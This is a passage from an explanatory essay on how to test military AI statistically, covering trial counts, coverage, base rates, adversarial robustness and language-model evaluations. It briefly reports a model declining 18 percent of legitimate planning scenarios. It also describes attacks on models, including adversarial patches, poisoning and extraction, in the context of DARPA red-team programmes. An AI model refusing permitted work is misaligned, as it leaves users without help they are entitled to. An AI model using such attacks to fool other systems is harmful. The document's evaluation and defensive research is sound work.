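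*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans for power by supposing that the true failure rate is about half the permitted one. If p₀ is the permitted rate and p₁ the true rate, the standard approximation is:

n ≈ [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and z₂ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. With a permitted failure rate of 5 percent and a true rate of 2.5 percent, the test needs roughly 380 trials. A programme that budgets for 59 trials is therefore relying on its tool being much better than the requirement.

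Smaller numbers sometimes appear in engineering papers. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites a case in which 14 runs may suffice to demonstrate 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. The rule above gives 22, so the smaller number must depend on some further assumption or information about the system.

### Combinations of conditions

Fifty-nine trials without a failure support a claim only about the mix of conditions the testers flew in. An official may want the stronger claim that the tool reaches 95 percent in every combination of conditions within its defined use. Suppose testers vary five conditions at three levels each: terrain (farmland, grassland or road), altitude (1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 metres), visibility (5, 10 or 20 km), the height of the sun, and how much of the vehicle is in view. That makes 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Running 59 trials in each would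 take 14,337 trials, or almost two years of daily flying at 20 trials a day.

Even then, the results would be hard to interpret. A tool with 99 percent reliability in every combination would fail at least once in about 109 of the 243. If its reliability were 95 percent everywhere, about 12 combinations would pass without a failure by luck.

Systems that move and act by themselves face many more conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors ranging from sun angle and surface hardness to wildlife, bystanders and enemy actions, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Twenty factors with three levels each produce about 3.5 billion combinations.

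Designed experiments reduce the burden by changing several conditions at once and fitting a statistical model to all the results together. A common model for successes and failures is logistic regression:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + terrain effect + altitude effect + visibility effect + sun effect + exposure effect

where p is the probability of success in a given combination. Each three-level condition needs two numbers, so the model has 11 in all, and adding an interaction between every pair of conditions brings it to 51. Every trial at 3,000 metres helps to estimate the altitude effect, whatever the terrain below. A few hundred well-chosen trials can then say something about all 243 combinations, including those that nobody flew.

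Testers can rely on fewer tests only if their statistical model is right. If the tool fails only when low sun, thin haze and a half-hidden vehicle occur together, a model limited to pairs of conditions will average that failure with the successes and miss it. Results also have to change smoothly enough between tested points for testers to fill in the gaps. That is often a reasonable assumption for a missile's range, because physics constrains the curve. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, points out that machine learning has no comparable underlying theory. Designed experiments are still far better than flying wherever is convenient, but when the tool uses machine learning, testers need further flights to check the statistical model's predictions for untested combinations.

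Combinatorial testing has a more modest aim. Pairwise coverage requires every pair of levels, such as low sun with 5 km visibility, to appear in at least one test. The five conditions form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, for a total of 90. One flight includes ten of these combinations, and a well-chosen set of 11 flights includes all 90. Coverage is the proportion of valid combinations that a test set contains, so a set with 81 of the 90 has 90 percent pairwise coverage. The same definition applies to groups of three or more conditions.

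The evidence for testing only small combinations of conditions comes from ordinary software. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), empirical studies found that tests of two- to four-way combinations can reveal more than 90 percent of software failures. These tests can miss faults that require a larger combination, so testers usually add random tests. Testers must also reduce continuous conditions to separate values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. A test set that contains 5 km and 10 km of visibility counts as complete even if the tool has a weakness at 7 km.

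A more basic difficulty in applying the method to learned models is that they can fail intermittently under the same listed conditions. A conventional program that mishandles a pair of settings will often do so every time, so one test exposes the fault. The drone tool may find 80 percent of vehicles in a given combination of conditions and miss the rest because of details that nobody listed. If it succeeds in all 11 covering flights, the result supports 95 percent confidence only that its reliability is at least 76 percent, and only for the mix of conditions in those flights.

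Coverage is more useful for judging whether a data set is broad enough. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, propose using it to describe a model's operating envelope and to recognise when the model is leaving it. *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech, applies coverage to data throughout a system's life cycle. If a drone sends back a frame with a pair of conditions that no earlier test included, the analyst could at least get a warning.

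### Weighting results by actual use

Suppose that the Army wants to extend the drone tool's defined use to snow. In trials it finds 98 percent of vehicles in clear conditions and 70 percent in snow. If 90 percent of the trials take place in clear conditions, the overall score is:

(0.90 × 98%) + (0.10 × 70%) = 95.2%

The tool then goes to a northern unit that flies over snow 60 percent of the time:

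(0.40 × 98%) + (0.60 × 70%) = 81.2%

The two calculations use the same model and differ only in the operational profile, or how often each condition occurs in use. The model meets a requirement of "95 percent detection" under the first mix of conditions but falls far short under the second. If a defined use lists the permitted conditions without their frequencies, whether the model passes is open to dispute.

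Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that a software product's reliability depends on the environment it works in, and that a test predicts reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of operational use. They saw no way at the time to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another. Weighting avoids this problem when testers have a separate success rate for each condition and that rate is the same throughout the condition. If snow is one condition, for example, wet snow on trees and dry snow on a field would have to be equally difficult.

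The weighted figure can also be less certain than it looks. In 1,000 independent trials on the original mix, only 100 would be in snow. The snow result would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and the northern unit's 81.2 percent would have a margin of more than five. A tester who knew the unit's profile in advance would have flown far more of the trials over snow.

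But copying the profile exactly gives few trials to rare but dangerous conditions. The Department of Defense's guidebook for AI-enabled systems calls for statistically representative test data, but also warns that a model's worst behaviour may come at times critical to the mission. Testers can oversample those conditions and then use the weights to recover the average, provided that they also report the results for each condition, because an average of 95 percent may conceal a condition in which the tool is useless.

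### Rare targets and false alarms

A tool's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, depends heavily on how rare its targets are. Suppose a similar tool looks for missile launchers in an area containing 1,000 objects, ten of which are launchers. The tool detects 95 percent of launchers and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of everything else. On average, it flags 9.5 launchers and 49.5 of the 990 other objects, so about 16 percent of its 59 alerts are correct.

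In general, if b is the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), d the detection rate (recall) and f the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f]

On a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other objects, 95 percent of the same tool's alerts would be correct. Developers have good reason to use balanced sets, because a set with one launcher per hundred objects needs a great many images to measure how well the tool detects launchers. But a smaller share of alerts will be correct in a search where launchers are rare, and an analyst who has been told to expect 95 percent will trust them far too much.

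Raising the detection rate would barely help, because even if the tool found every launcher, only 17 percent of its alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 percent, and for 90 percent, to about 0.1 percent. By the zero-failure rule, showing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take a test on about 2,800 objects that are not launchers, with no false alarms. A precision of 16 percent could greatly help an analyst, who would inspect 59 objects instead of 1,000, but it would be disastrous as a basis for firing.

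A badly chosen test can make the problem worse. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical chemical agent detector whose developers are rewarded for a high probability of detecting an attack. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, and the false-alarm rate rises, possibly until troops can't use the detector. A zero-failure test that counts only misses gives developers the same incentive, because a tool can pass it by putting a box around everything.

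### Dependent trials, adaptive opponents and new conditions

The zero-failure rule requires independent trials. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 59 pictures of one tank in two seconds, and if the tool finds the tank in the first frame it will probably find it in the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

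where m is the number of frames in each pass and ρ is the correlation between results within a pass. Ten passes with 59 frames each give 590 frames. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 20 independent trials. Treated as independent, 590 successes would support a reliability of 99.5 percent, while 20 support roughly 86 percent. Flights on one range, on one day and past the same three borrowed tanks can be related in ways that are harder to measure.

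Dependence also makes backup systems less reliable than simple multiplication suggests. If two detectors each miss 5 percent of vehicles independently, both miss the same vehicle 0.25 percent of the time. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that even separately developed programs tend to fail together, because some inputs are inherently harder than others. Suppose a tenth of vehicles are half hidden, and each detector independently misses half of these but no others. Each detector still misses 5 percent of all vehicles, but both miss the same vehicle 2.5 percent of the time, ten times as often as in the first case. The same reasoning applies to an analyst who checks the tool's boxes, if hazy pictures are hard for both the analyst and the model.

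An opponent who adapts changes the operational profile that the tests relied on. Suppose that the tool finds 98 percent of vehicles in ordinary paint but only 40 percent of those in a certain pattern, and that 1 percent of the vehicles in the trials carry that pattern. The average is 97.4 percent. If the opponent learns about the weakness and repaints every vehicle, the success rate falls to 40 percent, and no number of extra trials on the old mix would have predicted that. When an opponent can choose tactics freely, the relevant number is the success rate against the most effective tactic available to them. Testers can look for that tactic only by attacking the system. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report from the Department's outside technical advisers, called for continuous assessment of adversary capabilities alongside continuous testing.

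Distribution shift has a similar effect without any hostile intent. Suppose a tool has reliability R on familiar inputs, but a share s of the inputs in service is unlike anything in the test. The trials give no evidence of how the tool performs on that share, so its overall reliability could lie anywhere between (1 − s)R and (1 − s)R + s. If R is 99 percent and s is 10 percent, the range is 89.1 to 99.1 percent. More trials on familiar inputs estimate R more precisely but leave the range just as wide. Measuring s, or keeping it small by enforcing the defined use, is more useful.

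### Very rare failures

When a requirement concerns catastrophes that should almost never happen, testing it would take an impossibly large number of trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight had to be one in a billion. Such a computer fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

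The NASA researchers also examined whether fixing bugs as they appear would reach the required reliability faster. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent. Extending the trend, they estimated that reaching the required rate would mean removing 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing faster than real time helps if a system handles few inputs in service. A model can work through recorded video overnight, but someone still has to establish whether each answer is right, which for the drone tool requires labelled pictures.

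Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by another route. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this probability of surviving a further t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one. To have the same chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it must first have run a billion without one. The requirement of no more than one failure per billion hours was less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

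Test records from a command and control system showed the diminishing returns. After 40 failures and fixes, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testing reveals common faults early and rare ones late, if at all. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in a repaired program or a retrained model has to come partly from a new test run without failures.

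*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show the same for them. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

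By March 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had travelled about 220 million miles, with 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The record is strong evidence on injuries, as the RAND figures would suggest, but it is still too short to be strong evidence on deaths. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would give only 91 percent confidence that the taxis' death rate is lower.

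Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the result is evidence only for that use. Waymo treats a new city as something to check, and Waymo (2026) gives separate results for Atlanta, where 5.4 million miles were enough to show fewer crashes that deployed airbags or caused injuries. Most of this evidence comes from carrying paying passengers in the intended conditions every day. An army rarely operates a weapon in its intended conditions, so it has few chances to collect evidence this way.

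Most military AI can still be tested usefully despite these limits. The drone tool needs a detection rate of perhaps 95 percent, which a test programme can readily demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because designers accept some risk of malfunction in return for protection from the enemy. Claims such as "this weapon will practically never fire on its own side" would take an impossible number of trials to establish, so a programme needs evidence other than counts of successful trials to support them.

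### Counting prior evidence

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor start with a degree of belief based on design reviews, simulation and earlier versions, and then update it with the test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a conservative form of this method and concludes that, for driverless cars, fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount.

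A simple version for the drone tool works as follows. The assessor believes with probability θ that the tool fails in at most one trial in 1,000. To be cautious, the calculation sets its failure rate at exactly that limit and puts all the remaining belief on a rate just above the permitted 5 percent, where a bad tool is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean trials, the odds that the tool is acceptable are:

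[θ / (1 − θ)] × (0.999 / 0.95)ⁿ

A confidence of 95 percent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

| Prior belief that the tool is very good | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 103 |
| 50% | 59 |
| 90% | 15 |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior belief can replace most of the flying, and in the last row it replaces all of it. The dispute is then about where that belief came from. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that it must have a scientific foundation and doubted that software developers usually had one. If an observer starts from ignorance, and a team's last n projects all succeeded, the probability that its next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a 90 percent belief in success, the team would therefore need eight successes in a row on sufficiently similar projects, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar software projects are.

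For the drone tool, simulated flights justify a strong belief only if the simulated pictures are as difficult as real ones, and results from last year's model do so only if retraining did not worsen performance. A programme office that wants to field the tool also benefits from a high θ. The method works best when someone outside the programme sets θ before seeing the results, and when the prior evidence would persuade a sceptic.

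The calculation can also include doubt about whether the test runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) did this for driverless cars and found that one more failure greatly increased the number of runs needed. If the assessor's prior doubt about independence was large enough relative to confidence in the car, no number of runs could support the claim.

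### Errors over many steps

An AI agent may need 100 steps to find an armoured battalion. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the probability of completing the task is r¹⁰⁰. For r = 0.99, this is about 37 percent. To complete 95 percent of tasks, the agent would need to get 99.95 percent of its steps right.

Assuming that an agent's steps are independent is at least as doubtful as assuming that flights in a series are, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose that 90 percent of tasks are easy and never cause a mistake, while in the other 10 percent each step fails one time in ten. The average step still succeeds 99 percent of the time, but the agent completes about 90 percent of tasks, instead of the 37 percent expected if steps were independent, because the mistakes are concentrated in a few tasks. An agent may also complete a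 task despite a failed step if it notices the mistake and corrects it.

But testers may have measured the 99 percent on clean inputs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors carry over from step to step in a real task, which changes what repeated trials of a single step can show. If slightly wrong coordinates or a vague summary lower each step's success rate to 97 percent, the agent completes only about 5 percent of its tasks.

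Testers can avoid assuming that errors within a task are independent by treating the whole task as one trial. Fifty-nine tasks without a failure support 95 percent reliability for the task, as long as the tasks themselves are independent and representative. If steps were independent, showing the required 99.95 percent reliability for single steps would take 5,841 steps without an error. That is about as many as 59 tasks contain, so testing steps separately saves very little testing. The agent also has to stay the same throughout the 59 tasks, and an agent that carries memories from one task to the next changes between them.

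## Laboratory tests of models

Each trial in a laboratory test is a stored image or a written question, and a computer can run thousands overnight, so sample size is less of a problem than on a test range. The harder problem is choosing trials that resemble the defined use. For some tasks, it is hard even to agree on the right answer.

### Choosing and labelling the test data

If the developers of the drone-camera tool shuffle all the video frames from 50 flights and set aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set, recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The model can then score well by memorising particular tanks in particular fields. Splitting the data by flight removes these near-copies. Splitting it by site and season is better still, because the model is then tested on farmland that is absent from the training data.

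Language models make this harder, because vendors train them on much of the public internet and seldom disclose exactly what they used. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the test *WARBENCH* from 136 engagements in wars since 1945. They removed all names, then checked whether models had memorised the history anyway by giving each model the opening of a scenario and looking for continuations that matched the historical record. A second, statistical check needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, so they could run it only on open models. The closed models, which got the highest scores, went through only the first, weaker check. Any scenario that failed was discarded.

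Writing new questions and keeping them private is safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology did this in July 2026 with a civilian platform that grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Vendors' own tests give weaker evidence. The company EdgeRunner adapted a small language model for troops to use offline. It trained the model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and wrote four military tests for it. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model matches or exceeds GPT-5 on these tests, except at one reasoning setting on the combat medic test and one on the general military knowledge test. This is plausible, since specialised training often helps small models a lot, but the company chose both the training records and the tests. A buyer would want to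 repeat the comparison with its own questions.

Scores also depend on how accurate the labels are. Analysts who label the drone video by eye will overlook some half-hidden vehicles, and if a model finds one of these, scorers will count it as a false alarm. Testers can avoid this by parking the vehicles themselves and logging each position. They can't do this with video of a real enemy, so two analysts usually label each frame separately and a third settles their disagreements.

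### Scores and thresholds

Before counting correct boxes, testers must decide how closely a box has to fit the vehicle. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's box and the labelled box divided by the total area the two cover. If two boxes 40 pixels wide and 20 high are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, they share 600 pixels out of 1,000 and score 0.6. Many tests count a box as correct if it scores at least 0.5. That is enough to direct an analyst to part of the image, but a seeker aiming at an engine compartment would need a much tighter fit.

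The model gives each box a confidence score, and the display shows only the boxes above the alert threshold. Suppose the defined use requires a recall of 90 percent and allows one false box a minute, because analysts stop looking if there are more. Testers use the validation set to find the lowest threshold that keeps false boxes within the limit, then run the test set without changing that threshold. If recall is 82 percent, the model fails for this use, though it might pass for searching recorded video, where an analyst has time to dismiss more false boxes.

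The minimum should reflect how well people do the job now. The National Academies committee expected users to judge any AI system against performance before AI. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times later cited, Maven, the military's image-analysis system, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent.

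Here too, accuracy varied widely around the average. If a quarter of the images came from adverse conditions and Maven got 30 percent of those right, it must have got 70 percent of the others right to reach its overall average. The data are at least two years old and may not describe Maven today.

### The Air Force targeting experiment of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right about 25 percent of the time on this second set of data.

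The 90 percent figure was the program's confidence in its own answers after conditions changed, when it was getting three-quarters of them wrong. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, only Simpson's remark that the program did well when everything was perfect.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90 percent of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Testers can measure this by sorting the answers into bands of similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

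ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in band k and N is the total. If all of the Air Force program's answers had a confidence near 0.9, its error on the second feed would have been about 0.65. Calibration matters because the alert threshold works on confidence. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would have removed few of the wrong answers, and an analyst who saw "90 percent" on the screen would have had no reason to doubt them.

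The public account doesn't give the number of images. It also can't show which change made the model perform worse, because the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together. A laboratory with the necessary pictures could separate these effects by testing all eight combinations of old and new settings. Defense One points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers increasingly use artificial images instead. These may be fine for training, but in a test set they partly measure how well the model handles images made with that particular software.

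A defined use that specified the sensor and the viewing angle would have excluded the second feed. Someone would still have had to notice that the feed had changed, because the change did not show in the program's confidence.

### Noise, patches and paint

Robustness tests start with natural disturbances such as haze, blur and a dirty lens. Testers add one disturbance to a fixed set of images in increasing amounts and plot how recall falls. Because nothing else about the images changes, the testers can attribute the fall to the disturbance.

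An attacker can do far more damage with much smaller changes. Suppose the attacker may change each of the n numbers in a frame by at most ε, and gᵢ is the sensitivity of the model's "tank" score to number i. If the changes are small and the attacker chooses the worst direction for every one, the score falls by about:

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Random noise of the same size pushes the score up in some places and down in others, and most of this cancels. Its typical effect is only:

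ε × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

If the sensitivities are all similar in size, the attack is √n times as strong as the noise. For a high-definition frame with 6.2 million numbers, the attack is about 2,500 times as strong. A tool can therefore perform well on noisy images and still fail against a change too faint for an analyst to see.

This kind of digital attack requires access to the video feed, and usually to the model or a good copy of it. A physical attack requires no access to the feed or the computer at the moment of use. The opponent paints a pattern on the vehicle or attaches a printed patch. The pattern or patch has to work from many angles and distances, so it tends to be conspicuous. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, cites a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a person would still have recognized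 it as a stop sign.

DARPA announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) that year. Existing defences mostly worked against specific attacks known in advance, and GARD aimed to develop more general ones. In the call for proposals, which had the same title, DARPA asked for theory, algorithms and ways to evaluate them.

DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed produced by GARD that runs a defence repeatedly against a range of attacks and lets testers alter the scenario. The attacks come from a software library that covers evasion (fooling a finished model), poisoning (corrupting its training data), extraction (copying the model) and inference (recovering information about the training data). The programme also used a public set of photographs of real adversarial patches. GARD's manager said in a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov that one aim was to help researchers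 avoid common mistakes in evaluating their own defences. A typical mistake in this field is to test a defence only against old attacks, when a real opponent would design a new one to defeat it.

By March 2024 DARPA had handed defensive tools from GARD to the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Army has also funded a successor to the testbed, Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library*. GARD does not seem to have produced a conclusive defence. DARPA's page for a newer programme, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

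DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. An attack that works under those conditions may not work from 2,000 metres through dust. To test attacks in more realistic conditions, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a red team, a group that plays the opponent, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and then drones. Both carry colour cameras, but the ground vehicles also have laser rangefinders and the drones have thermal cameras, so a patch that fools one sensor may not be enough. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the attackers will get different amounts of information about the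 target, to show how much inside knowledge matters.

The programme's hypothesis, according to a DARPA presentation (2025), is that a red team will assess systems more effectively if it has new tools for combining physical, electronic, cyber and AI attacks. This tests the red team, so the programme could succeed without producing a failure rate for any vehicle.

The plan was for 24 months of work, including nine with ground vehicles and nine with drones. DARPA appears to have published no results by early December 2026, and the contracts are recent. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May.

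### Do language models give the same advice twice?

A detector draws the same boxes each time it processes the same frame, unless its developers have added randomness. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so one run produces only one of several possible answers.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise an American president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt, compared all 190 pairs and repeated this 20 times for each model. They used a second language model to score how much the answers in each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. On ordinary questions and answers, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and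 changing the meaning produced 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as showing some difference in meaning.

All five models gave answers that differed in meaning. In the OpenAI models tested, lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the variation but didn't remove it. In most of them, rewording the prompt at a temperature of zero caused about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2 did. Staff officers won't always phrase a question the same way, so a unit can't get consistent advice just by changing this setting.

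The score may exaggerate how far the advice conflicts. One pair of answers scored 0.73, among the highest values, although a president could follow nearly all the advice in both at the same time. The first answer recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, and $200 million for automated ship defences.

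Variation also fell when the question became narrower. Every model became more consistent when it had to respond to an incident in which a ship misfired and caused casualties, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable replies. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports similar evidence. Most models' answers formed tight clusters across 30 repeats in each set of conditions, in tasks that included controlling a drone's navigation. A well-defined use may therefore make a language model more consistent as well as easier to test.

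*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, and varying the country and framing produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

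On prompts about escalation, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. They chose the same option in all five runs on only 43 percent of these prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. In 24 percent of cases, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

The runs disagreed more on some prompts than on others. All five runs agreed on 43 percent of prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. If every prompt were equally unstable, the second figure would be about 83 percent. Some prompts must therefore have got nearly the same answer every time, while the answers to others were close to random. Testers need to know which prompts are unstable, because a single average doesn't show users when to ask again.

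Consistency does not prove good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of responses. The tests also have no agreed correct answers. Models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, which could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine. Multiple-choice questions can also exclude answers that models would otherwise give. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 40 of 136 responses, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

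### Accuracy and invented answers

Li and colleagues scored models' accuracy on military planning with a ten-point checklist covering the choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, then converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores of the best closed, large open and small models among the nine they tested.

| Setting | Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Phi-3 Mini |
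|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or desert | 18 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Mixed or coastal | 32 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Mountain or forest | 58 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Urban | 28 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Terrain may not be the whole cause, because each setting contains different battles and those in open country may have been easier in other ways. The tests with missing information are stronger evidence because they used the same scenarios and changed only the text. Claude's overall score fell from 0.84 with full information to 0.74 with 40 percent of the sentences missing and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. Replacing 40 percent of the data points with conflicting ones did more harm, cutting the score to 0.48.

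When given less information, models rarely responded with requests for clarification or with more caution. They tended to rely on whatever information remained, such as raw troop numbers. When reports conflicted, they often used only one.

The scores come from three AI judges, all of which were also among the models tested. On 27 scenarios, AI judges matched human experts' legal verdicts 89 percent of the time with a checklist and 71 percent of the time using their own judgement, so a checklist is clearly worth writing. But even with a checklist, the 11 percent error rate is large compared with the 3.5-point gap in legal compliance between the top two models, which scored 92.0 and 88.5 percent. The order of the leading models is therefore less certain than the gap between large and small models. Refusals need a separate count because a model that refuses to answer doesn't help a planner,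 however lawful its other answers are. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18 percent of the scenarios.

None of these three experiments directly measures how often a model invents facts. A tester could measure this by giving the model a file of reports and calculating the share of its statements that no report supports. The tester should also ask some questions that the file can't answer, to check whether the model responds that the information is missing. Even then, the count would miss some serious mistakes. In a 2025 Air Force trial of AI planning aids, an officer gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Every item in such a plan could be real, so none would count as invented. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that errors this subtle take more expertise to catch, which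 also makes them expensive to score.

### Mystic Depot

Each of these research teams built its own software, questions and scoring, so a programme office can't readily compare their results. On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a common evaluation harness. An evaluation harness is software that gives any model the same tasks, then records and scores the answers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the project, called Mystic Depot.

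The government wanted a harness that could run on unclassified networks, classified clouds and computers with no outside connection. It had to simulate poor communications, launch automated attacks on the model, and test new models as they arrived. It also had to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The design had to give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", a condition quoted by Michael Peck, a Defense News correspondent.

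Vendors also had to propose a method for writing benchmarks, the sets of tasks and scoring rules that the harness would run. According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks had to break a mission's needs into measurable tasks, resist gaming and separate good performance from mediocre. Baselines were to come from open models, which is sensible because a tester can keep a copy of an open model and rerun it years later, whereas a vendor can withdraw a closed one.

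Separating the harness from the benchmark suits the policy of defined uses, since many programmes could share the harness software while each wrote benchmark tasks for its own use. Writing the tasks is the harder job. A harness could rank a new model within days, fast enough for the Department's 30-day target, but the ranking would be of little use to a unit whose work the benchmark didn't cover.

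Companies had until 24 March to respond. By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have announced a winner or released a benchmark.

### Comparing versions

Laboratory tests are at their best when they compare two models, or two versions of one, on identical inputs. Suppose the old version of the drone tool finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles and the retrained one finds 920. With separate samples, a difference that small could easily be luck. With the same images, only the disagreements matter. If the new version finds 50 vehicles that the old one missed, and misses 30 that the old one found, the test statistic is:

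z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) ≈ 2.2

If the versions were equally good, a gap this large would arise only about 3 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The 30 new misses are still worth examining, because if 25 of them are on roads, retraining has improved average performance but made the tool worse on one of its approved kinds of terrain.

The same method shows the effects of changes that a vendor might regard as minor. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a laptop, then compressed them by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16, and reran all 136 scenarios. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of lawful recommendations fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. All three models performed poorly even before compression, and larger ones may decline less, but a score for the full version can't replace a test of the compressed one.

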